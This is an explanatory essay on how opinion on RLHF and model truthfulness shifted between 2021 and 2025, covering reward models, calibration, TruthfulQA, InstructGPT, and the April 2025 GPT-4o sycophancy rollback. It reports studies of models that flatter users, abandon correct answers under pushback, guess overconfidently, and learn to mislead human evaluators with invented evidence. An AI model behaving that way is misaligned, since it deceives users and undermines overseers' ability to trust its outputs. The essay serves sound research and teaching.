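# How opinion shifted on RLHF and truthfulness, 2021 to 2025

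## What RLHF does, and why it was expected to make models truthful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Human raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summarizing text. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT, and DeepMind and Anthropic also adopted it.

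In 2022 OpenAI listed greater truthfulness among the results of RLHF. By 2025 much of the discussion was about its side effects, including overconfidence, flattery, and guessing when a model should have admitted it didn't know. The way RLHF works explains much of both views.

### The training procedure

Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Most of the early experiments used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as the base model. A base model continues text plausibly. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because both patterns occur in its training data.

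In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the models that brought RLHF to general instruction-following. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for SFT. Their team of about 40 contractors also ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs from best to worst. Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

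The reward model learns from these comparisons. It takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. For a pair in which the rater preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gap between two scores therefore stands for the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The comparison records which answer won and leaves out the reason. An answer may win because it is accurate, or because it is longer or more polite, and the label is the same. The labels are noisy too: InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

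Reinforcement learning comes last. The SFT model, now called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The policy trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

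Here $D$ is the collection of prompts, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the SFT model. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)]$, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. If the policy makes some answer ten times as likely as it was after SFT, that answer incurs a charge of about $2.3\beta$, to set against whatever reward it gains. (The final InstructGPT models had one more term, which kept them good at predicting ordinary text and so limited losses on standard language tests.)

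In this formula, an answer's truth can matter only through $r$, and only to the extent that raters noticed and cared about it when they chose between answers.

The penalty is there because $r$ only approximates the raters' judgments. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that it stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps the output close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. Using an early version of their reward model, they trained policies with penalties of different strengths and asked people to compare the summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores ran opposite to human preferences. Even without extreme optimisation, there was a measurable, unintended bias toward longer summaries.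 When people improved a summary by an edit that shortened it, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, whereas human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and hallucination

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a paper on standards for what AI systems assert, distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods, while an honest system avoids asserting anything it does not believe. A model that repeats an outdated population figure from its training text may be honest, but it is still wrong. A model that never answers is perfectly truthful and honest by these definitions, so any useful measure must also account for whether the answers contain information.

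Most research in this area measures truthfulness rather than honesty, because testing honesty requires knowing what a model believes as well as what it outputs. Ouyang and colleagues write that they had no way of inferring the beliefs of a "big black box". Evans and colleagues have another reason to prefer truthfulness as a standard. If a falsehood earns reward and only honesty is checked, training may push the system towards believing it.

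Hallucination is a looser term. Ouyang and colleagues use it to mean adding information that the input does not contain, in tasks such as summarising a supplied text. By that definition, even a correct detail is a hallucination if the source text lacks it. Other researchers apply the word to any invented fact, so hallucination rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

Calibration concerns confidence. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence each, about 80 of them should be right. The confidence may be the probability that the model computes for its answer, or a figure that it states when someone asks, and the two can disagree. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it. One sorts the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence and computes

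$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Take a model that gives 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
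| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.12, all of it from overconfidence in the upper group.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If 32 of the 40 less confident answers had been right, the ECE would be 0.20 with two bins. With one bin, average confidence would be 0.78 and accuracy 0.74, so the ECE would drop to 0.04, because the overconfidence of one group would partly cancel the underconfidence of the other. For this reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The Brier score needs no bins, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate of the probability. In the table above, restating the 90% answers at 70% would cut the Brier score from 0.246 to 0.222.

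A model can also be well calibrated without knowing much. If it is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question, its ECE is zero. In practice, models are often accurate but poorly calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Five scored worse than a random guesser who always reports 25% confidence, several despite reasonable accuracy.

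### The case in 2021

The hope that human feedback would make models more truthful rested on an explanation of why base models say false things. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) argued that a model can produce falsehoods because it has learned the patterns in its training data poorly, or because it has learned them well. GPT-3 gets a long multiplication wrong because it has not mastered the pattern, and a larger model should do better. But when someone asks what happens if you smash a mirror, "seven years of bad luck" is a good prediction of what people write. They called such answers imitative falsehoods and expected them to become more common as models got better at prediction.

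Their benchmark consists of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. They wrote 437 of the questions by testing candidates on the largest GPT-3 model and discarding those it consistently got right. They then used that experience to write the other 380 without testing them. Answers are judged by literal truth, so a claim that holds only within astrology counts as false. "No comment" counts as truthful, and human judges separately mark whether each answer is informative.

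The best of the original models, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. The gap was much wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the human.

Larger models did worse on the main measure, the share of answers that were true. With the default prompt, GPT-3's share fell from 37.0% at 350 million parameters to 20.4% at 175 billion. The GPT-Neo/J models, which played no part in selecting the questions, showed a similar decline, and larger models did better when the authors changed a few words to turn each question into plain trivia. Both results suggest that the decline didn't arise just because the questions were picked to trip the largest GPT-3. A more important qualification is that small models were often "truthful" because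 they gave answers with no content. The share of GPT-3's answers that were both true and informative rose slightly over the same range of sizes, from 14.2% to 18.2%. The larger models gave informative answers more often, but most of those answers were false.

Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning models on an objective other than imitating web text was more promising than making them bigger. They named RLHF as one candidate, citing the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues. This was an inference, since the original experiments included no model trained with RLHF. The closest evidence was the effect of prompting, which was mixed. With the careful prompt, the largest GPT-3's share of true answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1%, but its share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Most of the gain came from the model declining to give a definite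 answer, which is better than asserting myths but well short of answering correctly.

Imitation has another defect, which affects simple gaps in knowledge as well as popular myths. Evans and colleagues note in a footnote that GPT-3 does not learn to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, because the people who wrote its training text had different gaps in their knowledge. Alignment researchers had worked through this problem before the end of 2021, and it applies especially to SFT.

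Suppose a contractor who knows the date of an obscure treaty writes it down in a plain, confident sentence. The model in training may have no information about that treaty. What it can pick up from many such examples is the manner: questions about treaties get a definite year. Asked about another one, it produces a likely-looking year and states it as firmly as the contractor would. In symbols, let $h$ be the facts that the contractor has and the model lacks. The best available imitation of the contractor is

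$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_h P(y\mid x,h)\,P(h),$$

and drawing an answer from that distribution amounts to guessing some $h$ and then carrying on as if it were established. Nothing in the output marks the guess. Where the model has more information than the contractor, the error runs the other way, and it learns to hedge or look things up needlessly. More capable models would not escape, because matching the demonstrator remains the objective at any size.

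A reward can do better here, because it scores the model's own answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is $p-3(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.75. To maximise its reward, the model therefore needs a good estimate of its chance of being right. There was some reason to think that base models already had the information needed for such estimates. Evans and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.81 between GPT-3's confidence and its accuracy on standardised tests, though a model with such a correlation can still be overconfident throughout.

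From the start, the argument came with the caveat that it assumes a reward that punishes confident errors, which is hard to write down. A reward model can be trained on human choices instead, but the policy can then exploit that model's mistakes, as had already happened with the over-optimised summaries. The KL penalty limits this, but it penalises a change that corrects overconfidence as much as any other change of the same size. So a model trained with SFT and then RLHF might end up with the faults of imitation, the faults that come from exploiting the reward, both, or neither.

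In October 2021 Evans and colleagues put the danger more strongly. They argued that if people do not reliably penalise falsehoods, a system that learns from human reactions will probably produce some, selected because they earn reward. GPT-3's errors were mostly aimless and therefore fairly harmless, whereas falsehoods optimised in this way would be persuasive. This could happen without anyone intending it, since the operator may want only clicks, and the system need only be able to generate plausible statements and generalise about which ones succeed. Their main examples were adverts and headlines, so the passage is not a forecast about paid raters comparing chatbot answers. But their reasoning also applies there, because checking whether a statement is true takes time, and it is easier to judge whether it is witty or appealing.

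The same paper lists RLHF among the techniques that could improve truthfulness, provided that raters check statements carefully against clear criteria. Owain Evans co-wrote both this paper and *TruthfulQA*, so the hope and the warning came partly from the same person. The two papers appeared within two months of each other, before the InstructGPT paper of March 2022. Both the hope and the warning depend on whether the people giving feedback catch falsehoods and mark them down. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness, Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to put helpfulness first in the comparisons that trained the reward model, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

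## Early measurements: fewer falsehoods, worse calibration

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on January 27, 2022 and made it the default on its API, the service through which developers use its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented the new models as better than GPT-3 at following instructions and also "more truthful and less toxic". In a table, OpenAI gave scores for GPT-3, for models trained with SFT alone, and for InstructGPT:

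| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Closed-domain hallucination (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |

InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on both measures, and OpenAI highlighted that comparison. But in closed-domain tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up more than twice as often as the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models.

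In the paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported hallucination rates of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. The GPT-3 figure matches the table's 0.414, but the InstructGPT figure does not match the table's 0.172, and OpenAI did not explain the difference. The two InstructGPT figures may belong to different variants of the RLHF model, since the researchers trained it both with and without the extra term that preserved its skill at predicting ordinary text. By either figure, RLHF roughly halved GPT-3's rate but did worse than SFT.

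The SFT score on TruthfulQA, 0.206, may be low because the model mostly declined to answer. In the paper's detailed results, 0.206 is the share of answers from the largest SFT model that were both true and informative under one prompt, which told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Under that prompt, 85.2% of its answers counted as true. OpenAI may have taken its figure from there, but the other two TruthfulQA scores have no such match in the paper, so the link is uncertain.

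### The correction to the TruthfulQA score

InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA soon looked smaller. In February 2022 the benchmark's creators, Evans, Lin and Hilton, compared new models from several labs. (Jacob Hilton was also a co-author of the InstructGPT paper.) OpenAI had scored InstructGPT's answers with an automatic judge, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to predict human ratings, which had agreed with people about 90% of the time on earlier families of models. Evans, Lin and Hilton had people rate a random subset of InstructGPT's answers, and the results were lower than OpenAI's.

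They traced the problem to InstructGPT's style. The model often wrote that a question was hard to answer definitively because the answer depended on several factors. Such a response is false if those factors don't make the question hard. But in the judge's training examples, answers with caveats tended to be true, so the judge scored the hedged answers too highly. It probably overrated informativeness too, because long answers usually mention some concrete facts without necessarily asserting them.

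The hedging probably came from the human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedged answers in general. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately, then listed factors such as the size and weight of the cannonball. So the hedging that raters had encouraged for the sake of honesty also inflated the truthfulness score.

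By March, Ouyang and colleagues had human ratings and described "small but significant improvements" in true and informative answers. In their introduction, they still wrote that InstructGPT gave such answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In the NeurIPS version later that year, they changed "about twice as often" to "more often" and thanked Evans and Lin for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains.

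A real improvement remained. It appeared without any instruction to be truthful, and it was only a couple of percentage points smaller on the questions that Lin and colleagues had not filtered against GPT-3. When the prompt offered "I have no comment" as an answer, the RLHF models were also better than GPT-3 at giving it instead of stating a falsehood. The exception was the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

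### Anthropic's more cautious position

Anthropic reported a similar gain in April 2022 but drew a more guarded conclusion. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that RLHF raised the company's large models' scores on TruthfulQA, and that the effect grew with model size. The test was multiple-choice, so a model could not raise its score by hedging. The instructions to crowdworkers suggested that lying isn't helpful and asked them to choose "helpful and honest" responses, which the researchers thought presumably contributed to the gain.

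The researchers' lab had helped develop RLHF, and their scores were favourable, but they wrote that they did not expect RLHF to be the best approach to honesty. They thought that techniques other than pure human feedback might be more efficient and effective, since many sources of truth do not depend on human judgment. They also distinguished the faithful use of evidence, which models with web search were already improving, from a model's honesty about itself, which they expected to need more work.

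### Could reinforcement learning cure hallucination?

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, made a more hopeful case on April 19, 2023, in a talk that Berkeley News published as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. Like the alignment researchers of 2021, he blamed much hallucination on training models to imitate answers that contain facts the models don't know. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that he expected the same problem when a small model trains on ChatGPT's output.

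His remedy combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning. Demonstrations can show a model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit an error, but they cannot teach it when to do so, because that depends on what the particular model knows. Reinforcement learning can, if the reward penalizes invented answers more heavily than admissions of ignorance. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, wrote that he had puzzled for a while over why reinforcement learning would be better than demonstrations, and considered its effect on hallucination as one possible explanation.

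Schulman's argument requires that a model can tell, at least roughly, whether it knows an answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by Anthropic, provided evidence for this. The researchers trained a base model with 52 billion parameters to predict whether it would answer a trivia question correctly. They then measured how often a question it could answer got a higher prediction than one it couldn't. Guessing would give 50%. The model reached 86% on new trivia questions and 93% on arithmetic, but the ability did not transfer reliably to other kinds of question. On a task of completing the last word of a passage, the model reached only 61%, which rose to 85% when the researchers trained it on that task as well.

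InstructGPT's own figures are the obvious objection. If reinforcement learning cures hallucination, it is odd that the RLHF models hallucinated at 17% and the SFT models at 8%. This is good evidence that RLHF, as OpenAI practised it in 2022, was no cure. It is weaker evidence against Schulman's proposal, for several reasons:

- In closed-domain tasks the facts are in the prompt. The gap between what the contractor knows and what the model knows, which is central to his argument, matters much less there than in a question about an obscure treaty.
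- Closed question answering, summarisation and extraction made up less than 9% of the prompts behind the reward model's training data, so raters had few occasions to penalise this fault.
- The comparison isn't a clean before and after. OpenAI trained the SFT models in the table for 16 passes over the demonstrations. The RLHF models began from a different SFT stage, with two passes and some ordinary web text mixed in.
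- The reward model had no explicit penalty for invention of the kind Schulman wanted.

Length may also have contributed, since longer answers have more room for unsupported details, but the published rates do not adjust for length.

### Why RLHF sharpens a model's probabilities

The fall in calibration has a simpler explanation, which follows from the objective that RLHF maximises. For a single prompt $x$, the objective is the average, over the policy's answers, of

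$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Now define a new distribution that multiplies each SFT probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log[\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)]+\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

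$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose the SFT model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, the reward model scores A higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The odds on A start at 7 to 3, and training multiplies them by $e^{1/0.5}=e^2$, or about 7.4. The odds become about 17 to 1, which raises A's probability to about 95%.

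InstructGPT used a $\beta$ of only 0.02, so at the optimum a reward gap of 0.04 would produce the same shift. That gap corresponds to a 51% chance that a rater prefers A, so even a slight preference can sharpen a model strongly. Real training stops short of the optimum, and the final InstructGPT models had the extra term for predicting ordinary text, so their probabilities may not have moved that far.

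Whether sharpening harms calibration depends on what the reward model can detect. If a well-calibrated SFT model splits 70/30 on each of 100 questions, its likelier answer is right 70 times. If the reward model always scores that answer higher by 1, the policy ends up with 95% confidence and the same 70% accuracy. If the reward model could always identify the right answer, the policy would give it 95% in 70 cases and 76% in the other 30. The policy's likelier answer would then be right every time, with an average confidence of 89%, making the policy slightly underconfident. Overconfidence arises when the reward strengthens a guess without adding information about whether it is right. This is a danger when the reward model starts from a similar base model and raters cannot check every fact.

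Some of this can be undone without retraining. Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities as it produces an answer. At temperature $T$, each probability $p$ becomes proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so values above 1 flatten the distribution. In the example, a temperature of about 3.4 returns the 95% to 70%. Applied to other questions with the same reward gap, it gives:

| Before RLHF | After RLHF | After RLHF, at temperature 3.4 |
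|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 67% |
| 70% | 95% | 70% |
| 90% | 99% | 78% |

A single temperature restores the original probabilities on every question only if the reward was highest for the answers the model already gave the highest probability. Specifically, $r/\beta$ must equal $(T-1)\log\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ plus a constant for each prompt. Temperature also never changes which answer is most likely, so it cannot reverse a case in which the reward made B more likely than A.

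### What the labs measured

Bai and colleagues had noted that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer outputs. Kadavath and colleagues ran what they called a quick experiment to see how this affected calibration. Their base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. After RLHF, the models looked badly miscalibrated, which did not surprise the researchers, since this training tends to collapse predictions towards whatever earns the most reward. But the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the calibration on three different evaluations. In terms of the derivation, RLHF had mostly sharpened the probabilities uniformly, which a temperature can reverse. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that a temperature could not fix.

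OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed both effects in one model. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but it improved greatly after RLHF. On part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. The report's before-and-after calibration plots became common evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident.

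The plots do not show that GPT-4 had lost knowledge, however. OpenAI measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to each lettered option. In a base model, that probability predicts which letter comes next, and on an exam question it works as an estimate of which answer is right. After RLHF, it is the probability that the model will give that answer. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, someone asking the question wants the model to give it every time, not 80% of the time. A model that does this will look overconfident on such a plot, even if it could still report 80% when asked.

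This defence works best when the model has to choose a letter. It doesn't guarantee that the model would report 80%, because training a reward model on preferences between answers doesn't necessarily teach it to score stated probabilities correctly. Either way, developers who had used the computed probabilities to decide when to trust an answer lost a useful signal.

### Confidence in words

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether the information was still available. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence in words or numbers, and compared these statements with the models' probabilities of giving each answer. On three question-answering benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, the stated confidence was usually better calibrated, often cutting the expected calibration error (ECE) by about half. So asking the models for their confidence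 could recover at least some of the information their probabilities had lost.

But *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that deployed models rarely expressed uncertainty unless asked, even when they were wrong. When prompted to express confidence, they were wrong in an average of 47% of their confident answers. The paper found a likely cause in the preference data and reward models, which were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. InstructGPT, whose contractors were told to reward humility, hedged too much. The two cases suggest that RLHF can increase or decrease hedging, depending largely on what raters reward.

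The gain on TruthfulQA did not appear in every model either. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained open models with up to about seven billion parameters on Anthropic's public preference data. Truthfulness on the benchmark fell, and most of the loss came at the SFT stage, before any reinforcement learning. Comparing only a base model with a finished chatbot could therefore lead someone to blame RLHF for damage that SFT did. The drop in these relatively small models is consistent with the earlier results, since Anthropic's gains were in its large models and the one InstructGPT model that failed to improve was the smallest.

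The same difficulty affects more recent evidence. Vempala's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues on theoretical grounds that post-training destroys calibration by penalising "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. The 2026 *ConfidenceBench* results show that current models are still poorly calibrated, but the test compared only finished models. To measure how much of the problem comes from post-training, and from which stage, researchers would need the base and intermediate versions of the same models, as OpenAI had for GPT-4.

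## Sycophancy, from research finding to the GPT-4o rollback

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. A sycophantic chatbot may accept a false premise, praise weak work, or drop a correct answer as soon as the user objects. *Truthful AI* had warned in 2021 that training on people's reactions could select for pleasing falsehoods. However, the first large measurements, at the end of 2022, did not clearly show that RLHF was the cause. The problem came to the general public's attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update for being too flattering.

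### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Suppose a user with a cold writes, "Antibiotics kill viruses, so how do I get my doctor to prescribe some?" One answer explains that antibiotics do nothing against viruses, while another accepts the premise and offers tips for the appointment. A rater may prefer the second answer because they share the misconception, or because they find it more supportive even though they know the premise is false. If enough raters choose it, the reward model learns to score agreement above correction, and reinforcement learning then makes agreement more common.

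That last step can turn a small bias in either direction into a large one. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, and the reward model therefore scores it about 0.2 higher. If the SFT model agreed with the user 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, optimal training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, so the model ends up agreeing about 65% of the time. If raters had instead picked the correction 55% of the time, the same training would have cut agreement to about 3%.

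Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version for answers that vary in quality. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then training changes the probability of agreement by

$$\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\!\left(A(x,y),\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same constant as in the earlier formula for the optimal policy. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to carry more of the exponential weight. It is close to zero if the model almost never agreed in the first place, which leaves training little to amplify. Under heavy optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise sycophancy even if agreeing answers score worse on average. Under light optimisation, only the averages matter.

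So the share of raters who prefer agreement can be misleading. For example, if nine corrections in ten are dull and lose to the agreeing answer 60 to 40, while the tenth is excellent and wins 99 to 1, raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. Yet corrections have a slightly higher average reward, and light optimisation makes the model less sycophantic.

### Sycophancy before RLHF

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published the first large study of sycophancy, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, in December 2022. In its tests, a fictional user gives a short biography that includes an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks a multiple-choice question about it. The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) reproduces a typical prompt in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*. Alice, a researcher who thinks her field is making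 remarkable progress, asks whether most recent work on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track. A sycophantic model answers that it is not, to match Alice's view.

Agreement with the user rose sharply with model size. It was about as high before RLHF as after it, so RLHF neither created nor removed sycophancy on this test.

The result for base models puzzled nostalgebraist, since nothing in the prompt gives a text predictor reason to expect the assistant to share Alice's opinions. OpenAI's base models gave a different result on the questions about language research. The original davinci model agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, where 50% is chance, and larger models agreed no more often. An OpenAI researcher reported 56.7% for the GPT-4 base model. Two later models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, clearly did agree with users. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate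 highly rated answers, without reinforcement learning. Ethan Perez suggested that a different way of counting agreement might explain the gap between the labs, but a rerun with Anthropic's method gave much the same figures, and the discussion ended without an explanation.

### Five assistants and the data behind them

Perez and colleagues had relied on invented users and multiple-choice answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used more realistic conversations and found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat.

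- **Feedback:** the assistants praised a poem, argument or maths solution more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
- **Pushback:** when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", assistants often abandoned correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
- **Suggested answers:** a wrong answer that the user offered tentatively cut accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most robust.
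- **Repeated mistakes:** when the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often went along, even though they could name the right one if asked.

To see whether human preferences were responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then used these labels to predict which answer the human rater had chosen. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

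Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, but a five-point shift was enough in the antibiotics example.

Optimising against these preferences had mixed effects. The researchers drew up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers became less likely to follow a user's suggestions or repeat a wrong attribution. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated wrong attributions and gave biased feedback more often. Sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

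When Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before each conversation, the reward model selected less sycophantic answers than it did by default. In a test on 266 misconceptions, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they still lost 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also generally preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by picking each agreeing answer from 4,096 candidates and not letting the crowdworkers look anything up.

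### Approval without accuracy

Raters who cannot check an answer may also approve it because it is well argued, whether or not it flatters anyone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with small open models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it.

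RLHF made the evaluators approve more of the outputs, while the share of correct outputs barely changed:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

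The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. On these, the trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed evaluators' simple tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

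Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, dispute that this was a standard RLHF setup. They found that the code for the reading task cut passages so short during training that 86–88% of questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received none of the passage text. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by arguing more persuasively.

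They reran one of the three experiments with full passages, a newer model, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the new prompt must therefore also have made some difference.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out by design, because real raters do not have time to read long articles either. They had not explained this in the paper. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. The original results are still good evidence that people get worse at spotting errors when training rewards unchecked arguments, but weak evidence of how often this happens in commercial RLHF.

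### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The release finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That same month, OpenAI reported high hallucination rates for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

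OpenAI first explained the episode in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) found this account "relatively thin" but compared the longer one that followed on May 2 to a good postmortem of a service outage.

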